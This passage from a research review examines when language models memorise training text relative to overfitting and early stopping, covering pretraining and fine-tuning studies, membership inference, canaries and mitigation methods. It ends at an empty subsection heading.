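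At the epoch with the lowest test loss, the model had memorised nearly all the training strings of a highly varied language, and a sizeable share of those of a more repetitive one, by both the counterfactual and the contextual measure. By the fixed threshold, it had memorised none of the strings in the varied language and almost all of those in the repetitive one. The counterfactual and contextual results show that memorisation can occur before overtraining. They are less informative about overfitting, because they count every string with a score above zero, however small. Training loss is usually below test loss by that epoch, so a typical string counts as memorised almost automatically, whether or not the model could reproduce it.

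The phrase "local over-fitting" is compatible with Carlini's distinction between a global and a local phenomenon. By Feldman's identity, the overall gap is the average of what the model gains on each example by training on it. Memorising one string therefore adds to overfitting, but too little to notice in a large dataset.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that some memorisation is unavoidable when a model learns a language as well as it can. This is an observation about particular models and training methods, not a theorem like those of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues. Another experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows that some of the memorisation was avoidable. After each epoch, they calculated the share of test strings on which the loss had just risen and temporarily left out the same share of training strings, choosing those with the lowest loss. A string returned to training if the model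 began to forget it. At the epoch with the lowest test loss, contextual memorisation was lower than with ordinary training, and the average test loss was about the same or lower.

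## Pretraining: memorisation before validation loss rises

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned their models on small sets of strings for many epochs, so test loss had a clear minimum. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model trains on general text, test loss often has no clear minimum. The model processes hundreds of billions of tokens or more, most of them only once or a few times. On the first pass, every batch is new to the model, so training loss effectively measures performance on unseen text. Training and validation loss normally fall together until the developers stop training.

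The Pythia models, which supply much of the evidence, followed this pattern. Lesci and colleagues report that they were trained for 143,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens. For the models trained on the deduplicated Pile, this amounts to one and a half passes through 207 billion tokens. These models can complete many passages of the Pile word for word, although they should contain almost no memorised text if memorisation were a form of overtraining. They seem to contain very little when memorisation is measured by averages. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which membership inference on Pythia barely beat guessing.

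### Larger models memorise more before overtraining

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic study of how memorisation develops during the training of large language models, *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, and on the RoBERTa corpus, which has 39 billion. They measured memorisation as the share of training tokens that a model predicts correctly from the true preceding text, with no comparison to a model trained without that text. They date overfitting from the first epoch in which validation perplexity, and therefore validation loss, rises. They use "overfitting" to mean overtraining, so their title means that models memorise before validation loss rises.

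On WikiText-103, larger models generally predicted a greater share of training tokens correctly before their validation loss began to rise. They also needed fewer passes over the training data to reach 90%, even when Tirumala and colleagues held the learning rate fixed. Overtraining cannot explain this difference, which appeared before overtraining began.

This measure is training accuracy, as Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge, so it counts every token that the model could have predicted without training on the text. Suppose a small model gets 40% of its training tokens right and 37% of new ones, and a large model gets 55% and 52%. By this measure the large model has memorised far more, but both gained only three points from training on the text. The problem is worse for the RoBERTa corpus, which was too large for repeated passes, so the researchers scored each model on the batch it was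 using for its current update. If they took the score before the update, as training programs usually do, they measured accuracy on text that was mostly new to the model.

A high score also does not imply that an attacker could extract whole passages. If a model predicted each token with 90% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get 50 tokens in a row right only 0.5% of the time.

Models memorise nouns and numbers first, which is harder to attribute to general skill because grammar gives little help in predicting a particular name or number. Some names are still easy to predict because Wikipedia articles repeat the names of their subjects. In a 355-million-parameter model, accuracy on nouns, proper nouns and numerals rose noticeably faster than on verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that names and numbers act as identifiers for individual training examples.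 To test this, they put a unique number in front of every example, and a 125-million-parameter model memorised faster. They were surprised that part of the gain came just from enlarging the vocabulary to make room for the numbers. The order of memorisation matters for privacy because most secrets are names or numbers.

### Whether forgetting has a floor

Tirumala and colleagues also studied how models forget text that is not repeated. They took a partly trained model, trained it once on the whole validation set, and then resumed normal training. Accuracy on the validation set fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models, and it was almost the same whether they inserted the validation set at the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch.

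The floor includes whatever the model would have predicted anyway, and larger models predict more. Some of the floor does seem to be memory, because it rose by about a percentage point when the researchers inserted the text several times before moving on, and general ability is unlikely to explain that rise.

Lesci and colleagues correct for general ability by subtracting the improvement on held-out text. In the Pythia models, they found that memorisation of a batch levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on it, and that larger models retained more. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. Some memorisation therefore remains under this better measure, but not much. For many batches, the memorisation left at the end of the first pass was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the most recent batches were remembered best.

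In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on a larger scale. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in the data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and used the texts that appeared 0 times to measure what a model can predict without memorisation. By the end of training on 100 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter models showed no sign of having memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of the run. Text that appeared only in the last quarter was easier to extract than the same text spread over the whole run. Memorisation may therefore fall to almost nothing after 75 billion tokens of other text, although Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has stored.

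With the same planted texts, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. If too much training were the cause, one would expect the longer run to memorise more. The results from Smart Compose and the small Penn Treebank models had already suggested that the amount of other text between appearances of the same text matters.

### Common and rare passages

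The text that pretrained models reproduce is very mixed. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32:

- *Recitation* covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and scripture.
- *Reconstruction* covers repeating or counting patterns, which a model can continue without having trained on them.
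- *Recollection* covers everything else, meaning passages with at most five copies and no such pattern.

In every model, most memorised passages were recited. The share that were recollected grew from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Of the three categories, recollection is the closest to the original worry about a secret that occurs once or twice in the training data.

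*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, from September 2026, follows recited and recollected passages through the saved checkpoints of six Pythia models. For each model, the researchers drew 32 passages of each kind and, as controls, 32 common and 32 rare passages that the finished model could not complete. In the main model, which has a billion parameters, loss on the recited passages had separated from the controls by step 256, and loss on the recollected ones by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would later memorise, nearly double the figure for the controls. Around the same step, the model's score first levelled off on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The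 researchers conclude that much memorisation happens while a model is learning basic grammar, or even earlier.

For the recollected passages, the training schedule makes this conclusion doubtful. The first pass takes about 95,000 steps, so the model had processed about 1% of the data by step 1,000. If copies are scattered at random, a passage with five copies had a 5% chance of having appeared by then, and about a 43% chance by step 10,000. Since the model could not have memorised passages it had not yet processed, loss on most of these passages must have separated for another reason, probably because they resemble other text and were easier to predict from the start. Early memorisation is plausible for some recited passages because they have so many copies, but a passage needed about 370 copies to appear once, on average, in the first 256 steps.

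In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that apparent memorisation of rare text often has another explanation. They read the rarest passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model seemed to have memorised. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and a fifth were slight variants of other texts, which a count of exact copies misses. The rest were number sequences, repetitions and combinations of common phrases. Checkpoints that had not yet been trained on some of the passages could still produce them.

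They then tested single appearances by putting a new text into one batch and training for another 200 steps. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of the text in a row, and only about 5 if the tokens were shuffled. Real pretraining batches were eight times as large, and larger batches weakened the effect. However, in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks they planted.

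Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reached a similar conclusion by examining attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. They trained image-recognition networks to classify passages by these weights. Recollected passages had no distinct pattern. A simpler division into guessed, recalled and unmemorised passages fitted the weights much better, and a significant share of the extractable passages fell into the guessed group.

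### Planting new text at different stages

A cleaner test of timing, also by Huang and colleagues, used text that could not have been in the Pile because it was published later. They continued training Pythia checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, each in two runs that were identical except that one included the new texts. Each new text appeared once in every 50,000 training examples. They measured the longest stretch of the text that the model could reproduce, after 40 appearances for a 160-million-parameter model and 20 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

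Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones, and the larger model reproduced longer stretches than the smaller one, even though the texts appeared half as many times in its training. The same trend held when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each text, which makes the text much like a canary. The models usually memorised shuffled texts less well than the originals, but the better-trained models still memorised a fair amount of them.

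This is good evidence against the overtraining account, because the later checkpoints were better language models and also better at storing text that a model could not predict from knowledge of language. However, the increase may not be steady over a whole run. Biderman and colleagues cite work suggesting that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training. They consider it an open problem to predict, without fully training a large model, which sequences it will memorise.

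### How the text is stored

If memorisation belonged to a late phase of training, one might expect to find it in parts of the network that do little else. *Don't Forget!* examines this by splitting each change in the loss on a passage into contributions from different sources, such as the passage's own appearance in the batch, the other training text and weight decay:

contribution to the loss = −(sensitivity of the passage's loss) × (size of the update) × cos(angle between them).

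The cosine is positive when an update points in a direction that lowers the loss on the passage. For updates from the passage itself, it averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other text worked against the recited passages from step 256 onwards, so these passages apparently need to appear repeatedly to counter the effect. The cosine with other text was near zero for both recollected passages and controls, so a lack of interference does not by itself explain why the model memorised one rare passage and not another. The researchers simulated the updates at saved checkpoints and left out the optimiser's momentum, which could bias the figures.

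They also used the contributions to choose which parameters to remove. They added up each parameter's contributions to lowering the loss on the memorised passages, up to a given step, then set the highest-scoring parameters of the finished model to zero. With contributions up to step 2,000, zeroing about one in 5,000 of the parameters outside the embeddings (the parameters that represent the input tokens) left almost none of the passages extractable. With contributions from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough. Loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller interventions. In the billion-parameter model, disabling one attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 passages extractable and raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25.

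Such a small set of parameters is unlikely to hold the text of all these passages. It is more probably part of a mechanism that the model needs to recall any of them, and a passage counts as removed if even one token is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the storage itself is entangled with general language ability. In their experiment, a control model that had never trained on the text correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens. For the remaining tokens, they copied internal values from the memorising model into the control model, which could make it produce the next one or two tokens of the text but hardly ever four. In most layers, over half of the successful transfers still worked when that layer's computation used the control model's own weights.

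Entanglement makes memorised text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tried three published removal methods on a small GPT-Neo model, then varied the prompts by shifting their position in the text or replacing a word. With these variations, the share of passages that could be recovered in full rose from 22% to 56% for two of the methods.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, agree that ordinary training entangles memorisation with general language ability, but show that this can be avoided. In a small experiment, they repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each among 20,000 others. Loss on the repeated stories fell together with validation loss, so memorisation did not happen in a separate late phase. Removing the repeated stories from the model afterwards damaged it more than removing random canaries did. Tests with canaries may therefore underestimate how hard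 it is to remove natural text.

Their alternative gives each training sequence its own selection of extra neurons, which are active only when that sequence appears. Details of the sequence build up in these neurons, protected from interference, and developers switch the neurons off after training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and validation loss, while validation loss stayed about as low as with ordinary training. The method needs consistent labels for repeated sequences, though it tolerated errors in up to 10% of them.

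*Apertus* (2025) describes two language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with a "Goldfish loss", which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the models never train on an unbroken passage. The developers planted extracts from Project Gutenberg books in the pretraining data, up to 128 times each. Neither model reproduced the extracts beyond the baseline level, even after prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Like other tests that look for matching text, this one would miss facts that a model expresses in new words.

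## Fine-tuning: memorisation while validation loss is flat or still falling

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to one task or one kind of text, such as a company's support tickets or a hospital's case notes. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, give two reasons why memorisation matters more at this stage. Fine-tuning data can be very private, whereas most pretraining text is public, and a great many people fine-tune models that only a few large companies pretrain.

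Small datasets also let fine-tuning reach the validation minimum within a few epochs. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used datasets from four business customers, typically with 5,000 training examples. Validation loss started to rise after about two epochs, and adding new examples lowered the loss but barely changed when the rise began. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), test perplexity started to rise at around epoch 3 when all the parameters were being trained. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the two reach their minimum at the same time.) A ten-epoch run can therefore include falling, flat and rising validation loss, and researchers can measure memorisation in each stage, which pretraining rarely allows.

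### Three phases

Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the Penn Treebank and 7,180 Enron emails. They tried three learning rates and repeated every experiment three times. Each run lasted 20 epochs, and after each epoch they recorded the validation perplexity and the success of a membership inference test.

The test compares the fine-tuned model M with a reference model R, which here is GPT-2 before fine-tuning:

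ratio(x) = Pr(x under R) ÷ Pr(x under M).

A low ratio means fine-tuning has made the text x much more likely. The test classifies x as a training example if its ratio is below a threshold, which is set so that the test misclassifies at most 10% of the validation examples. Recall is the share of training examples that the test correctly identifies. If the ratios were distributed alike for training and validation examples, recall would be about 10%.

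When Mireshghallah and colleagues plotted recall against validation perplexity, they saw three phases:

1. *Fitting and memorisation*: perplexity falls while recall rises.
2. *Memorisation only*: perplexity hardly changes, but recall keeps rising.
3. *Overfitting*: perplexity rises again.

They drew the first boundary by eye, where the curve became much steeper, and the second where validation perplexity began to rise. The third phase is therefore overtraining by definition, and memorisation can continue to grow during it. Recall also rose in both earlier phases, on all three datasets and with every fine-tuning method, so a large part of the memorisation came before overtraining.

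Mireshghallah and colleagues also say that the models memorised without overfitting, because the gap between training and validation perplexity stayed almost the same during the second phase. This is harder to accept, since a membership test of this kind relies on fine-tuning having raised the likelihood of training text more than that of validation text, and that difference normally appears as a gap. They also report in their appendix that recall increased with the gap for every method.

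The gap may have been too small to notice. If the logarithms of the ratios follow bell curves with the same spread for training and validation text, recall is 19% when the averages lie 0.4 standard deviations apart and 82% when they lie 2.2 apart. The spread can be narrow, because dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of what makes one text harder to predict than another. With a standard deviation of 0.01 bits per token, a gap of 0.022 bits per token would be enough for a recall of 82%. The second phase is thus good evidence that memorisation does not need overtraining, but it does not show memorisation in a model with no overfitting.

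### Is the flat phase a safe place to stop?

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, had already described a flat phase and drawn the opposite conclusion from it. They fine-tuned BERT, Google's language model, to recognise names in text after scrambling up to half of the training labels. Performance on the training and validation sets rose quickly, then levelled off for several epochs in a phase they call "settling". BERT began to learn the wrong labels only after this phase, while its validation performance got worse. With 30% of the labels wrong, validation performance during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. A network of the same design without pretraining had no such phase.

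One would expect this order of events if a network learnt the pattern first and stored stray facts only late. Tänzer and colleagues concluded that the exact stopping point matters little when fine-tuning a pretrained model, and that a fixed number of epochs can be enough. Mireshghallah and colleagues object that memorisation increases throughout the flat phase, so anyone who cares about privacy should stop training when that phase begins.

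Both observations can be correct, because the two groups measured different things. Tänzer and colleagues counted a wrong label as learnt once BERT gave it a higher probability than any other label. The probability of that label could rise from 1% to 30% without changing the prediction, but a membership test that uses the probabilities might detect the rise. A wrong label also contradicts what the model learns from the correctly labelled examples, whereas a Wikipedia article is consistent with what it learns from other English text.

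Still, the objection remains partly untested for BERT. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-2 and two related models, and did not run their membership test on a classifier trained on scrambled labels. Tänzer and colleagues found that they could identify the wrongly labelled examples from training loss alone, scoring over 90% on a measure that combines precision and recall. BERT's loss on those examples must therefore have stayed clearly higher than on the rest, so the model had at least not memorised their labels firmly.

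### Training only the output layer

The fine-tuning method greatly affected recall. Some developers save computation by training only the output layer, or head, which turns the network's internal values into probabilities for the next token. Others train only adapters, which are small modules added inside the network. To compare methods on Wikipedia, Mireshghallah and colleagues chose models with validation perplexities as similar as possible.

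| Part trained | Parameters (millions) | Validation perplexity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 38.6 | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| Whole model | 124.4 | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| First of 12 blocks | 7.1 | 24.39 | 22.2% |
| Last of 12 blocks | 7.1 | 24.05 | 21.3% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 21.75 | 15.2% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the number of trained parameters and their location together explain the result for the output layer. Number alone does not explain it, since the whole model has three times as many parameters, and neither does closeness to the output, since training only the last block gave a recall of 21.3%. Training the output layer improves validation perplexity slowly, and it had the longest first phase of any method. The output layer may therefore have to fit the training text much more closely to reach a perplexity that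 the whole model reaches early.

As in the batch-size experiment on the Penn Treebank, models with similar validation losses differed greatly in how much they had memorised. But overfitting may account for part of the difference, because on the Penn Treebank and the Enron emails, models with only the output layer trained had a consistently larger gap between training and validation perplexity.

The researchers also planted 50 copies of a canary, "the secret number is 940955", and measured its exposure, which can be at most 19.9 for a six-digit number. Across the three datasets, exposure was 10.8 to 12.0 when they trained the output layer and 1.3 to 7.0 when they trained the whole model. They describe this as consistent with the membership results, but the larger adapters do not fit this pattern. On two datasets, the adapters' exposure was 14.5 and 12.4, higher than the output layer's, although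 their recall on Wikipedia was among the lowest.

These exposures deserve little weight because they come from a single canary, measured in models chosen for a good balance between perplexity and privacy. Fifty copies are not necessarily a severe test, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the number of repetitions alone does not determine how strongly a model memorises a secret. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) gives some later support for the low risk from small add-ons, reporting that models fine-tuned with LoRA remained highly resistant to extraction, even under relaxed criteria for memorisation.

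### Exact copies in larger models

Membership inference can succeed even when a model would never write out the text. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, looked for exact copies instead. They fine-tuned eight Pythia, Llama and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, for up to 8 epochs on at most 5,000 examples. The datasets included news summaries, questions about medical abstracts and general instructions. They ran each experiment in two versions, one with task instructions in the examples (instruction tuning) and one with those instructions removed (domain adaptation).

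After every epoch, the model was prompted with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example, and the example counted as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or the task score was at its best. The model from the epoch with the best validation perplexity had also memorised more than the model from the epoch with the best task score. The usual form of early stopping therefore came too late to prevent much of the memorisation.

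Their measure has no baseline for passages that a model could have completed without this training, and it uses 20 tokens instead of the usual 50. Some of the copies may therefore be stock phrases, which Slack and Al Moubayed say are common in the news datasets. This affects the total number of memorised examples more than the timing of memorisation, since they also counted the newly memorised examples at each epoch.

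A score based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, can detect memorisation before it is complete. The score is the percentage of four-, five- and six-token runs in the true continuation that also occur anywhere in the model's output. A 20-token continuation contains 17 + 16 + 15 = 48 such runs. If the model gets only the first ten tokens right and no other runs match, 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 runs match and the score is 37.5%, whereas the exact test would record only a failure.

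One epoch before a model memorised an example, that example generally had a much higher score than examples the model never memorised. Slack and Al Moubayed based a stopping rule on this, ending training when the average score over the fine-tuning data exceeds 20%. A model would score roughly 20% if it got only the first seven tokens of every continuation right.

They also tried to prevent memorisation during training by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty applies when the model becomes much more confident about an n-gram than the pretrained model was, so the pretrained model has to run alongside it throughout training. They compared this regulariser with the Goldfish loss, which the developers of Apertus also used. The table gives averages over six of the models, with task performance shown as the difference from the best result without any of these measures.

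| Method | Examples memorised | Cost in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping rule | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| N-gram regulariser | 5.5% | 5.0 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 points |

Slack and Al Moubayed report that the regulariser cut memorisation by up to 40% compared with their own stopping rule. On average, it cut memorisation by about a third relative to that rule and by 70% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods reduced task performance, and the stopping rule reduced it most. Stopping early enough to halve memorisation meant stopping before the models had finished learning the task, as one would expect if memorisation and useful learning happen together.

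The researchers also trained only the last few layers of Llama 3 8B. The more layers they trained, the lower the n-gram score was in the first epochs and the higher it was in later ones. The ranking of the same methods could therefore depend on the epoch at which they are compared.

### Invented documents in a natural style

A planted random number has a clear baseline but does not resemble most private text. Real documents do, but their contents may already have been in the model's pretraining data. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used invented documents to avoid both problems. GPT-4o made up 100 events and wrote 15 documents about each, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches in which about 5% of the examples came from these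 1,500 documents and the rest from ordinary web text.

Before training, the models could complete almost none of the documents, and they never learnt to complete the held-out ones. Any exact recall of a 50-token ending therefore came from training on that document. Loss at first fell on both the training and held-out documents, then rose on the held-out ones. The strongest models could reproduce all the endings only well after the first 500 steps, which covered far fewer than five epochs. Complete word-for-word recall probably occurred here during overtraining, unlike much of the copying that Slack and Al Moubayed measured. The tests are not directly comparable, because 50 tokens are harder to reproduce than 20 and the fictional documents were mixed with a large amount of other text.

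The proportion of invented documents in each batch mattered a good deal. When they made up half or all of the batch, the models appeared to memorise them verbatim without generalising first. Similarly, when Kirchenbauer and colleagues replaced the documents with bare lists of the names, places and events in each story, the models overfitted almost at once, with little or no fall in validation loss. There were also far fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list more often. Whether memorisation starts while validation loss is falling therefore depends partly on whether training on the data can lower validation loss at all.

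The minimum validation loss also depended on the validation set, and was slightly lower when the held-out documents described events that the training set also covered than when the events were entirely new. Part of the apparent generalisation in the first case could be memory of the facts of a story, expressed in different words.

A multiple-choice test suggests that such memory for facts was slight. After training on documents about two-thirds of the events, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about those events. But it also improved from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the remaining events, which those documents did not cover. Nearly all of the 13-point gain on the events it was trained on must therefore have come from something more general than learnt facts, such as familiarity with the style of the stories.

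### Predicting what a model will memorise

If memorisation can begin in the first epoch, it would help to know before fine-tuning which examples are at risk. Slack and Al Moubayed's warning score requires a model that is already partly fine-tuned. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) found that the pretrained model contains most of the information needed to identify these examples.

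For every sequence in a dataset, they computed six features. One is how well the zlib program compresses the text. Two come from the pretrained model's loss: its perplexity on the sequence, and how unevenly the loss is spread over the tokens. The other three show how easily the model would learn the sequence. They are the length of the gradient, and the absolute and relative drop in loss after a single training step on that sequence alone:

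drop = L(θ) − L(θ − η × gradient of L),

where L is the loss on tokens 51 to 100 of the sequence, given the first 50, and θ stands for the pretrained parameters. After each measurement, the researchers discard the step and start again from the same parameters.

A classifier then learns which combinations of features lead to memorisation. It needs labels from one earlier fine-tuning run, but the developer does not have to fine-tune the target model first. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on a million sequences of 128 tokens for a single epoch. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly and could not do so before fine-tuning. The rate for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on the Enron emails. One epoch was therefore enough for exact copying, but the memorised sequences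 usually shared more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable sequences did, so parts of them appeared more than once during that epoch.

The classifier's accuracy is reported as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen memorised sequence higher than a randomly chosen one that was not memorised. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the Pythia model, the AUC ranged from 0.900 on conversations with chatbots to 0.999 on books, and it was at least 0.9 in most cases across three model families and six kinds of text. A classifier trained on one family also worked on the others, with an average AUC of 0.924.

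Memorisation is so rare that most flagged sequences may not be memorised even when the AUC is high. On web text, only about 6% of the sequences with the top 0.1% of scores were memorised. The ranking is still useful. For the Pythia model, the top 1% contained 95% of the memorised web text, though only 7% of the memorised conversations.

When Borkar and colleagues removed the top 10% of sequences and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest, the share of memorised sequences fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on computer code and from 0.86% to 0.01% on mathematical web pages. Removing a random 10% had little effect. Perplexity on held-out text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%. This small rise contrasts with Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, in which the most strongly memorised pictures were more valuable than average. One reason may be that the removed sequences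 often overlapped with others that stayed in the training set, so the model lost little information.

The features may work less well on some data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical text and found no correlation between the pretrained model's perplexity and later memorisation. It suggests that the dataset may have been too uniform for a correlation to appear. Perplexity is also only one of the six features that Borkar and colleagues use.

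A more serious limitation is that the classifier might miss memorised secrets. Memorised sequences were on average more compressible, less surprising to the pretrained model and quicker to learn than the others, whereas an unguessable number has the opposite properties. The classifier learns from exact copies of 50 tokens, so it might give a low score to an email whose number a model has stored if the model is unlikely to reproduce the surrounding words.

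## Sensitive records in fine-tuning data: what early stopping removes and what it leaves

A model can memorise a phone number without being able to reproduce the text around it, so detecting this requires measuring memorisation on the number itself. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) takes this approach, tracking phone numbers, addresses and diagnoses during fine-tuning, before and after validation loss reaches its minimum. Most of the models studied are Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

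### A twin trained on the other half

They split a dataset at random into two halves and fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model with the same settings, one on each half. For a record in the first half, the model that trained on it is the target, and its twin serves as the reference model. The *target reference advantage* (TRA) is the average, over the sensitive tokens, of

ln Pr(token under the target) − ln Pr(token under the twin).

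The natural logarithm gives a result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the target gives each of the four tokens of a phone number a probability of 1/2, and the twin gives each 1/10. The advantage is ln 5, or 1.6 nats per token, and the full phone number is 5⁴ = 625 times as likely under the target as under the twin. Anything the models can learn from either half, such as the usual format of a phone number, raises both probabilities and cancels out. TRA equals counterfactual memorisation when averaged over random splits and training runs.

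It also has an exact link to overfitting. Take the average over all the tokens that the loss covers, and over all the training examples. For one example, the advantage is the twin's loss minus the target's loss. The twin never trained on the example, so its loss there is, on average, its loss on new data. Because both models trained in the same way on equally large halves, the twin's expected loss on new data is the same as the target's. It follows that

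expected TRA = expected test loss − expected training loss,

which is the generalisation gap.

Feldman's identity for labels thus has a counterpart for token probabilities, and this counterpart rules out one reading of the claim that memorisation is not overfitting. If a model had no gap, its advantages over its twin would average zero, and it could favour one memorised record only by doing worse than the twin on others. The gap consists of memorisation, and the claim holds only in the weaker form that the gap does not show where the memorisation is. In one set of 35 configurations, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether the model's probabilities could separate training records from new ones at the validation minimum. The AUC was 0.730 on the secret alone, but 0.452 over all the tokens of a record, which is no better than guessing. The identity holds at every epoch, both before and after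 the minimum, so it does not affect the claim about overtraining.

Carlini and colleagues had already tried to clean data by comparing two models. They trained the models on non-overlapping parts of a training set and removed every sentence on which the two perplexities disagreed. This missed some secrets, and they point out that it cannot work if the same secret occurs in both parts, since both models then memorise it. TRA has the same limitation, but its task is easier. The 2019 filter had to decide whether to delete each sentence, and a few surprising digits may make little difference to the perplexity of a long sentence. TRA works token by token, and in most of these experiments the researchers average it over many secrets whose positions they know.

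### Three kinds of record

The study uses three collections, which differ in how much of the training target is secret.

- *Student essays*: in 6,535 real essays, curators had replaced names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with invented ones and labelled them. The model trains on every token, so the secrets are a tiny part of the target.
- *Job applications*: each of 4,396 invented dossiers contains several hundred words of emails, recruiters' notes and interview transcripts, written by GPT-5.5. The model reads a dossier and extracts the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address. The loss covers only these answers.
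- *Medical cases*: the researchers gave each of several thousand published case reports an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927. The model reads the case and names the diagnosis, and the loss covers only the diagnosis.

To test for memorisation in the second and third collections, the researchers remove the dossier or case report and give the model only the applicant's name and application number, or the patient's identifier, so it cannot copy the answer from the prompt. In the essays, they start the context after any earlier mention of the detail being tested.

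Besides TRA, they use three scores that need no twin: the probability of the secret, the same probability standardised by how uncertain the model is at each token, and exposure. They compute exposure against at most 63 other real values of the same type, so it cannot exceed 6 bits. For each score they calculate how well it separates secrets from the training data from secrets in held-out records:

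separation = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|.

A separation of 0 means the score does not distinguish them at all, and 1 means it always does. Low values are hard to interpret when the sample is small. With only 20 medical cases in the training set, chance alone can produce a separation of up to about 0.26.

### Before and after the validation minimum

The researchers followed 60 training runs and measured time in multiples of the epoch at which each run's validation loss was lowest. After the minimum, memorisation rose until about ten times that epoch and then levelled off. Before the minimum, memorisation differed between collections. It rose from the start in the essays and stayed flat in the applications. In the medical cases, validation loss reached its minimum within the first epoch or two, and memorisation was already rising by then.

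In these runs, the model had to predict a single secret for each application, a "portal number" that depends on details in the dossier through an unstated rule. The validation loss therefore measured only how well the model predicted the portal numbers of new applicants. A model that cannot find the rule soon learns what such numbers look like in general. If it then starts memorising individual numbers, it becomes more confident without becoming more accurate on new applicants, and validation loss rises. Memorisation came mostly from overtraining, and early stopping prevented most of it. When the training data are student essays, memorising a phone number that appears in one of them hardly affects the validation loss, which keeps falling as long as the model gets better at predicting student prose.

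Early stopping still left some memorisation in the applications. The 35 configurations used a longer version of the task, and the researchers trained each one twice, once to its validation minimum and once for a longer fixed period. Longer training raised the average advantage on the secret from 0.84 to 4.03 nats per token, so a typical token went from about twice as likely as under the twin to over fifty times as likely. The share of secrets that ranked ahead of all 63 decoys rose from 8% to 27%, compared with less than 2% expected by chance.

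The epoch at which validation loss reaches its minimum can also matter for leakage, even when the losses are nearly equal. In two runs with a billion-parameter model on the essays, validation losses after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02 nats, but the model from one epoch leaked about twice as much as the other. Following Mireshghallah and colleagues' advice to stop at the start of the flat phase would have made a considerable difference here.

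### A rare minority in an easy majority

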